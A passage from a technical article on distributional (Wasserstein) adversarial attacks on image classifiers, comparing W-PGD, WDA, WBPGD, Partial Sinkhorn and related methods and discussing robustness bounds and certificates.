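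One remedy is to compute the steps with a higher order than the ball's. The projection enforces the budget however the steps were computed, so an attacker in an order-2 ball can use the step formula for p = 4, which reduces a thousandfold difference in movement to a tenfold one.

A random start helps too, and some losses require it. The training method TRADES uses a loss that measures how much the network's output on the perturbed image differs from its output on the clean one. That loss is at its minimum when the two images are identical, so the gradient is zero if the attack starts from the clean image.

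### Batches that change the answer

Υ is an average over the whole dataset. If the code computes it separately for each batch, every batch moves by the same average amount, however steep or flat the loss is there. The table shows the effect on the earlier example with p = 2 and δ = 0.1, where a pointwise attack has a predicted rise of 0.200:

| Batches (gradient norms) | Υ in each batch | Predicted rise in average loss |
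|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 4 | 2.35 | 0.235 |
| 1, 4 and 1, 2 | 2.92 and 1.58 | 0.225 |
| 1, 1 and 2, 4 | 1.00 and 3.16 | 0.208 |

The last split loses most of the advantage of sharing the budget. If shuffling the dataset and rerunning the attack noticeably changes the result, the batches are affecting it.

For training, where a pass over all the data before every update is too slow, Bai and colleagues give each batch its own budget in proportion to its sensitivity:

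$$\delta_B=\delta\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon}.$$

In the last row of the table, the two batches would receive budgets of 0.043 and 0.135 instead of 0.1 each, which restores the original allocation for the first step. The formula is for p = 2, and for other orders the ratio has to be raised to the power q − 1.

Bai and colleagues compared this method with W-PGD on the whole dataset for five networks, using batches of 512 and δ = 8/255. The accuracies were probably measured on training images, since they are well above the same networks' test accuracies. The last column shows how much of the drop from pointwise to whole-dataset accuracy occurs with batch budgets.

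| Network and its training data | Pointwise PGD | Batch budgets | Whole dataset | Share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, original images | 70.61% | 63.99% | 57.56% | 51% |
| Chen and Lee, original images | 76.27% | 68.61% | 61.32% | 51% |
| Gowal, extra photographs | 80.58% | 70.16% | 67.02% | 77% |
| Cui, synthetic images | 90.49% | 76.57% | 76.54% | 100% |
| Wang, synthetic images | 90.64% | 78.19% | 77.21% | 93% |

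Bai and colleagues call the batch version "slightly less effective". That description fits the networks trained on synthetic images, but on the first two networks the batch version lowers accuracy only half as much as the non-batch version. One likely reason is that the method fixes each batch's budget at the start, so if a batch's images are misclassified early, its unused budget can't go to other batches.

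Υ is estimated from a random 10% of the training set, and it can be fairly volatile during fine-tuning. An estimate that is 10% too low makes every batch budget 11% too large, which puts the dataset outside the Wasserstein ball. This is a small inaccuracy in training, but it would invalidate a test result.

### Budgets too large for the theory

Bai and colleagues (2023) used the linear approximation behind the step formula to derive a lower bound on accuracy under attack. At a pointwise budget of 8/255, the bound for some networks was higher than their accuracy under AutoAttack, so it was not a true lower bound for them.

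The projection becomes unstable at smaller budgets when p is finite, because the images with the largest gradients move several times further than δ. For order-2 attacks at r = ∞, Bai and colleagues studied the bound at budgets of 1/510 and 1/255, at most an eighth of the usual value.

W-PGD handles a large δ better because it recomputes the gradients at each step, so the approximation only has to be accurate over a single step. When it is, a step should raise the average loss by about αΥ before the projection. If the rise is much smaller, the step is too long, and the attacker should halve α and double the number of steps.

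Even then, the attack can stop at a poor local maximum. A clear symptom is accuracy that rises as δ increases. Every dataset in the smaller ball is also in the larger one, so the attacker can always reuse the result from the smaller budget or start the next run from it.

### A checklist

1. Recompute the distance after the last step. Use the images exactly as saved, after clipping and rounding, and include the whole test set. An own-image distance of at most δ is sufficient. If it is larger, find the optimal matching within each label, and if that distance also exceeds δ, rescale the displacements and count the errors again. A distance well below δ with many images still correctly classified points to steps that are too short or gradients that have vanished.

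2. Keep the best iterate. Count the errors on the whole dataset after each projection and save the dataset with the lowest accuracy. This costs almost nothing, because the next gradient step computes the network's outputs anyway.

3. Compare the result with a pointwise attack at the same δ and r. W-PGD has failed if it leaves accuracy higher. On the 2023 averages, this check exposes cross-entropy and DLR at r = ∞. It needs a strong pointwise attack: for the network by Gowal and colleagues, 20-step PGD gave 66.44% and AutoAttack 62.80%, so a W-PGD result of 65% would pass against one and fail against the other.

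4. Vary the loss, the number of steps and the random start, and report the lowest accuracy from any single run. Don't count an image as misclassified because some run managed to flip it, as testers do for pointwise attacks. If two runs each spend the full budget on different images, combining their successes at p = 2 takes a distance of √2 × δ, 41% over the limit.

5. Test the code on a problem with a known answer. For a linear classifier, an image's distance to the boundary between two classes is the difference in their scores divided by the dual norm of the difference in their weights. An attacker who moves images whole does best by flipping the nearest ones first until the budget runs out, so a short sorting program gives the answer. The four-image example is a case of this, with an answer of 25%. An undefended network makes a good second test. Le and colleagues ran W-PGD at p = 2, r =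 ∞ and δ = 8/255 on one with 94.78% clean accuracy, and its accuracy fell to zero.

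## Other ways to spend the shared budget

W-PGD moves images most where the loss is steepest. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy should instead consider each image's distance to the nearest point that the network misclassifies. That distance is the smallest movement that causes an error, and moving the image any farther wastes budget. Some later attacks allocate the budget by this distance, and they reduce accuracy much more than W-PGD does on the same networks.

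### Cheapest images first

Suppose four correctly classified images lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6 from the decision boundary, with p = 2 and δ = 1.5. A pointwise attacker can move each image by up to 1.5 and flips only the first, so the error rate is 25%. With a shared budget, the squared distances can total 4 × 1.5² = 9. Flipping the first two images uses 1 + 4 = 5, which leaves 4. Flipping the third would take 9, but a distribution in the Wasserstein ball may split an image's weight, so the attacker moves 4/9 of the third image's weight across the boundary and leaves the rest in place. The error rate is then (1 + 1 + 4/9)/4, or about 61%.

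Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, showed that the worst case always has this form. Let μᵢ be the weight of image i (1/n in an ordinary test set), dᵢ its distance to the boundary, and vᵢ the weight that the attacker moves across. The highest possible error rate is

$$\max_v\ \sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i d_i^p\,v_i\le\delta^p,\quad 0\le v_i\le\mu_i.$$

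This is a *fractional knapsack problem*, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with items that may be cut. Every unit of weight moved counts equally, so the solution is to take the images in order of distance, nearest first, until the budget runs out. Images that the network already misclassifies have distance zero and use none of the budget.

A short argument confirms that no cleverer distribution exists. Choose any price t > 0 per unit of transport cost. Moving weight from image i to a misclassified point costs at least dᵢᵖ, so the gain of 1 minus the price paid is at most 1 − t dᵢᵖ. Weight that stays on the correct side gains nothing. Adding up over the dataset,

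$$\text{error}\ \le\ t\,\delta^p+\sum_i\mu_i\max(0,\,1-t\,d_i^p).$$

In the example, t = 1/9 gives 0.25 + (8/9 + 5/9)/4 = 0.611, the same error rate that the greedy rule reached. Ho-Nguyen and Wright rely on a theorem by Blanchet and Murthy that the duality gap is always zero at the best choice of t.

The table gives the lowest possible accuracy on these four images at other budgets.

| δ | Pointwise | Shared, images moved whole | Shared, weight may split |
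|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 24% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 10% |

The gap between the last two columns is large only because there are four images. The greedy rule never has to split more than one image, so with n images, splitting adds less than 1/n to the error rate. On 10,000 test images, it adds less than 0.01 percentage points, however steep the network's loss is.

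Ho-Nguyen and Wright also express the result through *conditional value-at-risk*, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. In these terms, the attacker can't push the error rate above ρ if the nearest fraction ρ of the images contribute at least δᵖ to the average p-th power of the distances. A network resists a shared budget only if its most vulnerable images are well inside the boundary. In the example, moving the fourth image from distance 6 to distance 60 doesn't change the error rate the attacker can reach at δ = 1.5.

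The attacker needs to know the distances. A formula gives them for a linear classifier, but they are hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so the attacker has to search for nearby errors instead.

### WDA: find the errors, then allocate the weight

Le and colleagues built their Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) around this rule and credit Ho-Nguyen and Wright with the knapsack form. In WDA, the attacker first collects candidate points for each image, then decides how much of the image's weight to send to each.

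The search for candidates starts from a correctly classified image and works as follows:

1. Pick the wrong classes with the highest scores. Le and colleagues used the top three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet.
2. For each of these rivals, take up to 16 steps of length δ/4 in the direction that most increases the rival's score minus the correct one. At r = ∞ this direction is the sign of the gradient.
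3. Stop at the first misclassified point, whichever wrong class it belongs to. The boundary lies somewhere between this point and the previous one.
4. Test the midpoint between them. If the network misclassifies it, it replaces the wrong end of the interval, and otherwise it replaces the correct end. Repeat this bisection eight times.
5. Keep the nearest misclassified point found for any rival.

The search lets an image move up to 4δ, which may be necessary for the image to receive more than an average share of the budget. The search doesn't project anything back into a ball.

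Bisection matters because the allocation stage counts any overshoot against the shared budget. In the four-image example, the steps have length 0.375. If each path heads straight for the boundary, the search first finds errors at distances 1.125, 2.25, 3 and 6. At those distances, the first two images use 6.33 of the budget instead of 5, and the total error rate falls from 61.1% to 57.4%. Eight halvings reduce the first two distances to 1.0005 and 2.001, which recovers almost all of the difference.

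In the second stage, let w with subscripts i and z be the weight that travels from image i to candidate z. Each image's own clean version is always one of its candidates. The attacker solves the linear program

$$\max_w\ \sum_i\sum_z w_{i,z}\,\ell(z)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad w_{i,z}\ge0,\quad \sum_z w_{i,z}=\mu_i\ \text{ for every } i,\quad \sum_i\sum_z d(x_i,z)^p\,w_{i,z}\le\delta^p.$$

An attack on accuracy sets ℓ(z) to 1 if the network misclassifies z and to 0 otherwise. Only the nearest misclassified candidate of each image is then useful, so the program reduces to the knapsack problem, which we can solve by sorting the distances. The general form also handles other losses, which Le and colleagues needed to compare cross-entropy with error rates, as described earlier. The weights are a coupling between the clean data and the attacked data, so the result is always inside the Wasserstein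 ball.

The attacked dataset needs at most N + 1 points, where N is the number of clean images. A linear program reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints, not counting the requirement that variables be nonnegative. Here, each image has one constraint that fixes its weight, and one more constraint enforces the budget, so at most N + 1 variables are positive. Every image needs at least one positive variable, so at most one image can have two. In the example, the first two images move, the fourth stays, and the third is split between two places, so the four images become five points.

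At p = ∞ the attacker just picks the worst candidate within δ of each image.

This design avoids the rescaling that made W-PGD's accuracy vary between 25% and 100% in the previous section's example. With the same boundary distances (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0) and δ = 0.5, allocating the budget by linear program gives an accuracy of 22%. The attack flips the three near images and uses the remaining budget to flip 11% of the fourth image's probability mass.

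However, points this close to the boundary may stop being errors when the image is saved. At δ = 8/255, the final bisection interval is about 0.00003 wide, while saving the image can round each pixel by up to 0.002.

The search as printed also has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, and the paper takes the input space to be all of ℝⁿ. W-PGD, by contrast, clips its images. Anyone comparing the two should check that the released code clips in both, because a search path that is allowed to leave the pixel range can reach a misclassification sooner.

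### Results on 18 networks

Le and colleagues ran WDA on ten networks for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and four for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They used all 10,000 test images of each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 ImageNet images. They measured distances with r = ∞ and set δ to 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

They also replaced WDA's search with existing attacks, including W-PGD, Auto-PGD with two losses, and the minimum-margin attack, which tries to reduce the lead of the correct class. They ran each attack once at δ and once at 4δ, then used 12 bisection steps between the clean image and any error it had found. AutoAttack was so slow that they tried it on only three networks.

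The table shows WDA's accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 with 84.59% clean accuracy.

| Source of candidate points | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDA's own search | 12.89% | 25.19% | 58.54% | 4 |
| W-PGD | 18.39% | 31.42% | 62.28% | 5 |
| Minimum-margin | 17.31% | 32.74% | 56.01% | 2 |
| AutoAttack | 18.93% | 34.96% | 55.54% | 104 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 19.97% | 36.42% | 58.39% | 5 |
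| Auto-PGD, DLR | 24.80% | 40.59% | 57.58% | 5 |

Plain W-PGD reduced this network's accuracy to 46.71% for p = 2. Every entry in the p = 2 column is lower, including those whose candidates came from pointwise attacks. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, combined with WDA's allocation, also gave lower accuracy than plain W-PGD on 17 of the 18 networks. On the other, an undefended network, both reduced accuracy to zero. An attacker therefore does better by searching image by image and sharing the budget afterwards than by sharing it at every gradient step.

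The linear program accounts for only part of the drop from 46.71% to 31.42%, because WDA could also use an extra W-PGD run at 4δ and the bisected points. Le and colleagues tested bisection separately, and it lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points at p = 1 and p = 2, depending on the dataset and attack. They didn't separate the effect of the larger run from that of the allocation.

Averages over each dataset at p = 2 show the same order. The W-PGD column averages Le and colleagues' results for the individual networks.

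| Dataset | W-PGD alone | WDA, W-PGD's points | WDA, own search | Minutes, W-PGD's points | Minutes, own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.56% | 33.63% | 29.52% | 49 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.24% | 14.21% | 9.08% | 44 | 22 |
| ImageNet | 35.10% | 25.06% | 17.71% | 73 | 48 |

On one H100 GPU, the minimum-margin attack was faster than WDA's search on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, taking 19 minutes on each. But it gave mean accuracies of 13.53% and 24.49%, respectively.

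WDA's own search gave the lowest accuracy at p = 2 on every defended network. It was less successful at the other two orders:

- At p = ∞, the minimum-margin attack did better on the ResNet-18 by 2.5 points. Being as close as possible to the boundary has no value there, since any error within δ counts equally. The allocation stage has little to add either, and changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points where Le and colleagues could compare it with assigning each image to a single point.
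- At p = 1, long moves are cheap, and the search's reach of 4δ probably becomes a limit. On the smallest ImageNet network it left 1.30%, while W-PGD's points brought accuracy down to zero. W-PGD can move individual images further than 4δ when it runs at a budget of 4δ.

The choice of attack also affects which network looks more robust. Under W-PGD at p = 2, the smaller of two CIFAR-10 networks by Bartoldson and colleagues keeps 56.80% accuracy, compared with 52.38% for one by Xu and colleagues. Under WDA with its own search, the Xu network is ahead, with 40.76% to 39.47%.

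These figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, because the search finds a nearby error that may not be the nearest. Under the knapsack form, if every distance found is 10% too long, the true accuracy at δ is the accuracy WDA reports at 1.1δ.

### Separating distance from direction

WDA abandons the gradient steps across the dataset. He and colleagues kept them but gave each input's distance its own variable. Their attack, Wasserstein budget projection gradient descent (WBPGD), writes a perturbed input as

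$$x'_i=x_i+b_i\,u_i,$$

where bᵢ is the distance that the attacker allots to input i, and uᵢ is a direction whose entries lie between −1 and 1. At r = ∞ the input then moves by at most bᵢ, and the shared constraint is that the average of bᵢᵖ stays within δᵖ.

The chain rule gives a separate gradient for each part:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial b_i}=\langle\nabla J(x'_i),\,u_i\rangle,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_i}=b_i\,\nabla J(x'_i).$$

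The gradient for bᵢ measures how much the loss rises if the input goes further in its current direction. The attacker uses it in place of the gradient norm to update the distance:

$$b_i\leftarrow b_i+\alpha\left(\frac{\partial J/\partial b_i}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1},$$

with Υ now the q-th-power average of these same quantities. A separate update adjusts uᵢ, and the projection then returns the inputs to the ball.

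This is identical to W-PGD on the first step. If uᵢ is the sign of the gradient, the gradient for bᵢ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the dual norm in W-PGD's formula. He and colleagues prove the equivalence in a lemma, but they evaluate both gradients at bᵢ = 0, where the gradient for uᵢ vanishes. Code therefore has to start from a small positive distance to have a direction to move in.

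W-PGD and WBPGD differ in later steps. Suppose an input has two entries, the attack has raised both by 0.1, and the gradient is now (3, −1). W-PGD sizes its next step by the gradient's norm, 3 + 1 = 4. But lowering the second entry needs no additional budget at r = ∞, because the first entry already sets the distance. In WBPGD the gradient for bᵢ is 3 − 1 = 2, so WBPGD gives this input less additional distance and handles the second entry in the direction update.

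He et al. compared the two attacks on the hedging networks described earlier, whose loss without an attack was 1.9280. In this comparison, the attacker changed only the simulated prices.

| δ | Loss under W-PGD | Loss under WBPGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9642 | 1.9642 |
| 0.1 | 2.4369 | 2.4466 |
| 0.3 | 4.5148 | 4.5771 |
| 0.5 | 7.5411 | 8.0745 |

The results agree to four decimal places at δ = 0.01, as expected where the linear approximation holds. The rise in loss is 2% larger under WBPGD at δ = 0.1 and 9.5% larger at δ = 0.5.

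Neither attack finds the worst case at large budgets. In a second version, the attacker could change both the prices and their simulated variance. The attacker could still change only the prices, using no more of the budget than before, so the maximum loss must be at least as high as in the price-only version. But at δ = 0.5, WBPGD reached a loss of only 7.7391, at least 0.33 below the optimum.

It isn't clear how much WBPGD would gain on image classifiers, because He and colleagues tested it only on hedging. In hedging, the attacker's goal is a higher loss, so no input is ever "already misclassified". On images, WBPGD would still allocate distance by the slope of the loss, and it would still need something like ReDLR to avoid wasting distance on images that are already misclassified.

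### Partial Sinkhorn

*Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2026) addresses the same waste with an entropic penalty. It works at p = 1 and measures the change to an image by the sum of its absolute pixel changes (r = 1). At p = 1, if the attacker replaces the loss with its linear approximation, the problem becomes a linear program that allocates the budget first to the images where the loss is steepest. With cross-entropy, those are the images the classifier already gets wrong.

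The method describes each image's perturbation by a table P, where P_jk is the amount of brightness moved from pixel j to pixel k. Each unit of brightness moved between two different pixels counts as 2, however far apart they are. One pixel loses a unit and another gains one, so the total for an image equals the sum of the absolute changes in its pixels. The budget limits the average of this total over all the images.

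The attack repeats two operations. It first replaces the loss with its tangent at the current images, which gives a gradient entry g_k for every pixel. It then minimizes the negative of that approximate loss plus λ times the sum of P_jk log P_jk. The solution is

$$P_{jk}=x_j\,\frac{\exp(g_k/\lambda-\gamma C_{jk})}{\sum_l\exp(g_l/\lambda-\gamma C_{jl})},$$

where x_j is the clean brightness of pixel j, C_jk is the cost, and γ is a price that the algorithm adjusts until the average cost meets the budget. Summing the columns of P gives the new image. Only the clean image is known in advance, so the algorithm rescales the rows of P but not its columns, hence "partial".

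The penalty makes the amount moved vary smoothly with the gradient. Without it, the attack can shift budget from one image to another with a slightly larger gradient until the second reaches the limit of the permitted pixel range. In Bertolace and colleagues' experiment on 1,000 synthetic points in the plane, the unpenalized attack pushes misclassified points to extreme positions, while the penalized attack mostly moves points near the boundary just across it.

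The penalty is a less direct remedy than ReDLR. It depends only on the table P, not on the classifier's outputs, so it affects a misclassified image the same way as a correctly classified one with the same gradient. It also spreads some brightness even where the gradient is zero.

Bertolace and colleagues prove that the limit of any convergent subsequence of the attack's iterates satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the penalized problem. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the input, which is true for a linear classifier with a convex loss but generally not for a neural network.

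The experiments on real images used linear classifiers on two pairs of MNIST digits, 0 against 1 and 3 against 8, and compared Partial Sinkhorn only with the one-step FGSM. At equal average absolute deviation (the summed pixel changes per image, averaged over images), Partial Sinkhorn reduced accuracy more than FGSM did. Its advantage was greatest for small perturbations, and the two attacks became comparable for large ones.

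That comparison favours Partial Sinkhorn by construction. FGSM is designed for a limit on the largest pixel change, so it changes all 784 pixels by the same amount, including those with almost no influence on the score. For a linear classifier, each unit of summed change therefore raises the loss in proportion to the *average* absolute weight. An attack designed for summed change can concentrate on the pixels with the largest weights, and would do better on this measure even if every image had the same budget. We therefore can't tell from this result how much of Partial Sinkhorn's advantage comes from sharing the budget or from the entropic penalty.

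A pointwise attack for r = 1 or WDA would have been a fairer comparison. For linear classifiers, the knapsack rule also gives a benchmark. The true optimum can be no stronger, because it must also respect the pixel range and the fixed total brightness.

Scaling up would also take a lot of time and memory. The attack averaged 7 outer and 56 inner iterations, and each inner loop took about 394 milliseconds for a batch of 64 images on one processor core. A table for one CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, would have 9.4 million entries.

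### Earlier attacks that treat the data as particles

The idea of attacking a whole distribution is older than W-PGD. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) treats the test images as particles that influence one another as they move. The method starts from a *Wasserstein gradient flow*, the path a distribution follows when it changes as steeply as possible, with steepness measured by the order-2 Wasserstein distance.

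In the better-performing of their two versions, each image takes a signed step along

$$\nabla J(x_i)+\frac cM\sum_{j=1}^M\Big[K(x_i,x_j)\,\nabla J(x_j)+\nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\Big],$$

where M is the number of images in the batch and c sets the strength of the coupling. K is a kernel that equals 1 when two images coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. The first term in the brackets lends an image the gradients of its neighbours, and the second pushes it away from them.

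After every step, however, the attack clips each image to within δ of its own clean version. Each image therefore has its own budget, which makes this a pointwise attack, even though the images share information during the search. If c = 0 or M = 1, the attack reduces to ordinary PGD.

Zheng and colleagues attacked three hardened networks: two from Mądry and colleagues, and one they trained themselves on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. All the budgets use r = ∞.

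| Dataset and δ | Random starts | PGD | Coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 50 | 89.49% | 88.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 10 | 68.54% | 65.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | None | 45.09% | 44.98% |

With these results, the attack topped the public leaderboards for Mądry and colleagues' networks in 2018. Defences have improved a great deal since. The strongest CIFAR-10 network in Le and colleagues' tests kept 73.82% accuracy at the same pointwise budget of 8/255 under the most effective attack they ran on it.

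Zheng and colleagues conjectured that the gain on CIFAR-10 was small because a sample of such varied photographs represents the underlying distribution poorly. The kernel's settings may be another reason. They chose its width so that K equals 1/M for two images at the median distance. With c = 1.1 and M = 200, as in the MNIST attack, the neighbours' gradients together have a weight of roughly 0.005, compared with 1 for the image's own gradient, so they can change the sign of a step only at pixels where the image's own gradient is very weak.

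Two later papers extend the flow idea. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves that repeated FGSM steps converge to a continuous flow as the step size shrinks to zero. It also constructs distributional adversaries, but under an order-∞ Wasserstein constraint, so each point again has its own limit. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) uses an order-2 constraint, under which the points share a budget, and argues that the resulting attack disrupts a fixed classifier more effectively than a pointwise one.

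## What the resulting accuracy figure means

The accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) attacked a network by Wang and colleagues at p = 2, r = ∞ and δ = 8/255 in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the WDA paper. An attack that leaves half of every image's weight on the clean version gave 74.80%, W-PGD gave 55.17%, and an early form of WDA gave 41.80%. All three are valid upper bounds for the same network and threat. The first attack could not have lowered accuracy below 46.6%, half the clean accuracy, however well it placed the other half of the weight.

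### The 2023 results, network by network

Bai and colleagues took their networks from RobustBench, which then had 60 for r = ∞ and 20 for r = 2. They ran W-PGD for 50 steps on the CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows four of the networks at r = ∞ and δ = 8/255. The pointwise figures come from AutoAttack and the distributional ones from W-PGD at p = 2 with ReDLR.

| Network | Clean | Pointwise | Distributional |
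|---|---|---|---|
| Wang (2023), large | 93.26% | 70.69% | 55.17% |
| Rebuffi (2021), large, extra photographs | 92.23% | 66.58% | 47.97% |
| Gowal (2021), large, synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.11% | 59.34% |
| Sehwag (2021), ResNeSt-152 | 87.21% | 62.79% | 56.67% |

The two networks that do best under AutoAttack do worst under W-PGD. Wang's network leads Gowal's by 4.6 percentage points under the pointwise attack but trails it by 4.2 under the distributional one. Their order under W-PGD also depends on the budget, as Wang's network is still ahead by 2.4 points at δ = 2/255 and by 0.7 at 4/255.

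Such a reversal is possible because accuracy under a pointwise attack depends only on how many images lie within δ of a misclassified point, while accuracy under a shared budget also depends on how far beyond δ the others are. With δ = 1 and p = 2, the squared distances moved by four images can total at most 4. Suppose network A has all four images at distance 1.1 from the boundary, and network B has one at 0.9 and three at 2. A pointwise attack leaves A at 100% and B at 75%. An attacker who shares the budget and moves images whole can flip three of A's images, using 3.63 of the 4 available, but only one of B's, so A falls to 25% and B stays at 75%.

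The real reversal is less certain than the one in this example because both accuracy figures are upper bounds. Wang's network has a robust accuracy of at most 55.17%, but that of Gowal's network could be even lower. Proving that Gowal's network is more robust would require a lower bound on its robust accuracy that exceeds an upper bound on Wang's.

### A first-order lower bound

Bai and colleagues also approached robust accuracy from below. Let A be the clean accuracy and A_δ the robust accuracy. Let J_right and J_wrong be the average losses on correctly classified and misclassified clean images. The average loss on the whole test set is then

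$$V(0)=A\,J_{\text{right}}+(1-A)\,J_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from A to A_δ, and the average loss within each of the two groups doesn't fall. The overall loss must then rise by at least (J_wrong − J_right)(A − A_δ). But for a small budget, the sensitivity theorem limits the rise to about δΥ. Rearranging gives a bound on the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy:

$$\frac{A_\delta}{A}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\delta\,\Upsilon}{J_{\text{wrong}}-V(0)}+o(\delta).$$

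For example, a network with 90% accuracy, J_right = 0.2 and J_wrong = 2.2 has V(0) = 0.4. If Υ = 20 and δ = 2/255, the loss can rise by about 0.157. The ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy is then at least 1 − 0.157/1.8 ≈ 0.913, so accuracy under attack is at least 82%.

In a second version of the bound, Bai and colleagues replace δΥ with the rise in loss that a one-step attack actually produces. They use whichever version gives the lower figure.

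The advantage of the bounds is their speed. For 100 images and the largest architecture, AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds, while the lower bound and a one-step upper bound together took 1.46 seconds. At that rate, all 10,000 test images would take about 66 hours with AutoAttack and about two and a half minutes with the bounds. The bounds are also about 50 times faster than a 50-step PGD attack.

The lower bound on the ratio is tighter for some networks than for others. At p = 2, r = ∞ and δ = 1/255, it was about 0.02 to 0.20 below the ratio that Bai and colleagues measured with an attack.

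### Why the lower bound is not a certificate

This bound holds only up to an error o(δ) of unknown size, so it is not a certificate, which would have to hold at the budget in use. At a pointwise budget of 8/255, the bound was already too high for some networks.

The bound can fail even when the loss is linear. Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, with ReDLR losses of −0.1, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.9, and a fifth wrongly, with a loss of 0. Suppose also that the loss at each correctly classified image rises by 1 per unit of distance until it reaches 0. With p = ∞ and δ = 0.11, Υ is 0.8 and V(0) is −0.56, so the bound on the ratio is 1 − 0.088/0.56 ≈ 0.84. But the attacker can flip the first image, which lowers the ratio to 3/4. In the formula, each flip raises the loss by the average gap between right and wrong answers, but the images nearest the boundary need a much smaller rise to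 flip.

Bai and colleagues make two assumptions to exclude such cases:

- Every distribution in the ball leaves accuracy strictly between 0 and 100%.
- No distribution in the ball shifts the correctly classified images, or the misclassified ones, by more than a distance negligible compared with δ.

The second assumption is too strong as printed. An attacker can move every image by δ in the same direction, which shifts both groups by exactly δ. If δ is small enough, no prediction changes.

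For a fixed test set with no image exactly on the boundary, the bound holds trivially as δ → 0. Let m be the smallest distance from a correctly classified image to the boundary. At finite p > 1, the attacker can flip at most (δ/m)ᵖ of the weight, which becomes negligible compared with δ. So 1 − cδ + o(δ) is a valid lower bound on the ratio for every c ≥ 0, and the limit is no reason to prefer the slope in the formula to any other.

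Bai and colleagues also estimated the worst-case loss V(δ) with 5 or 50 steps of W-PGD instead of one. More steps improve the estimate but take more computation. However, an attack can only underestimate V(δ), so the resulting "lower bound" on accuracy may still be too high.

### Lipschitz certificates

Le and colleagues' 2025 version contains bounds that hold at every budget. If the loss never rises by more than L per unit of distance, an attacker who moves the data by an average distance of δ can't raise the average loss by more than Lδ:

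$$V(\delta)\le V(0)+L\,\delta.$$

The certificate is for p = 1, but it also holds for higher orders, because at the same δ their balls lie inside the order-1 ball. L must bound the steepness everywhere in the input space, whereas Υ measures it at the test images.

A network built from ReLU units is linear on each of a finite number of regions. On region D, a matrix J_D turns a change in the input into a change in the scores. For cross-entropy, Le and colleagues give

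$$L=2^{1/s}\max_D\|J_D\|_{r\to s},\qquad \frac1r+\frac1s=1,$$

where the norm is the largest change in the scores, measured with index s, that an input change of length 1 can cause. They also derive a lower slope and a condition under which the two slopes coincide, so that the certificate is exact. Their illustration is a network with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units. A large image classifier has far too many regions to check one by one.

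The printed theorem needs two corrections. First, the factor should be 2^(1/r). The printed factor is correct at r = 2. At r = ∞ it is twice as large as necessary, so the bound still holds, but at r = 1 it is too small. If the scores are x and −x and the second class is correct, the slope of the cross-entropy approaches 2, but the formula gives L = 1. Second, the theorem should not include DLR, which has no Lipschitz constant because, like ReDLR, it can jump where the three highest scores are equal.

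Even a correct L can give a pessimistic bound. Le and colleagues give the example of a single data point at x = 2 and a loss with slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope 1/2 beyond. The certificate bounds the rise in loss by δ, but the attacker can achieve only δ/2.

These certificates bound the loss, and for cross-entropy this also bounds the error rate. The model gives the correct class of a misclassified image a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that image is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. The error rate under any attack is therefore at most (V(0) + Lδ)/0.69. If V(0) and Lδ are both 0.10, robust accuracy is at least 71%. But at r = ∞, δ = 8/255 and V(0) = 0.10, the bound no longer rules out a 100% error rate once L reaches 19. L is that large if the gradient at even one input averages just over 0.006 per pixel value.

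*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) certifies accuracy itself by adding random noise to each input, so that the classifier's average behaviour changes slowly as the input distribution shifts. Certifying the whole distribution takes roughly as many samples as existing methods need for a single image. But the guarantee applies to the randomized classifier, not to the original network that W-PGD attacks.

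### Who would attack a whole test set?

A budget shared across images is an odd way to describe a real attacker. Someone who wants to get one altered photograph past a filter has no other images to save budget on, while an attacker who sends thousands has more reason to worry about the most conspicuous ones than about the average. The attacker also needs the whole dataset in advance to allocate the budget as W-PGD does.

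The usual reply is that the ball can represent changes in the data that no attacker caused. Bai and colleagues connect the ball with performance on new data and with Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The 2022 certification paper treats an adversarial attack as one kind of data shift, with the same guarantee as a natural shift. On this view, robust accuracy is the worst accuracy one could see if the data differ somewhat from the test set. That is a good reason to study Wasserstein balls, but it justifies a particular δ only if a ball of that size contains the differences that occur.

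The usual Wasserstein balls are too small to include natural shifts in photographs. Brightening every pixel value by 0.1 moves a dataset by 0.1 at r = ∞, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. At r = 2, it moves the dataset by 5.5, eleven times the usual budget of 1/2. A change in the proportions of cats and dogs is infinitely far away, because the distance is defined so that labels cannot change.

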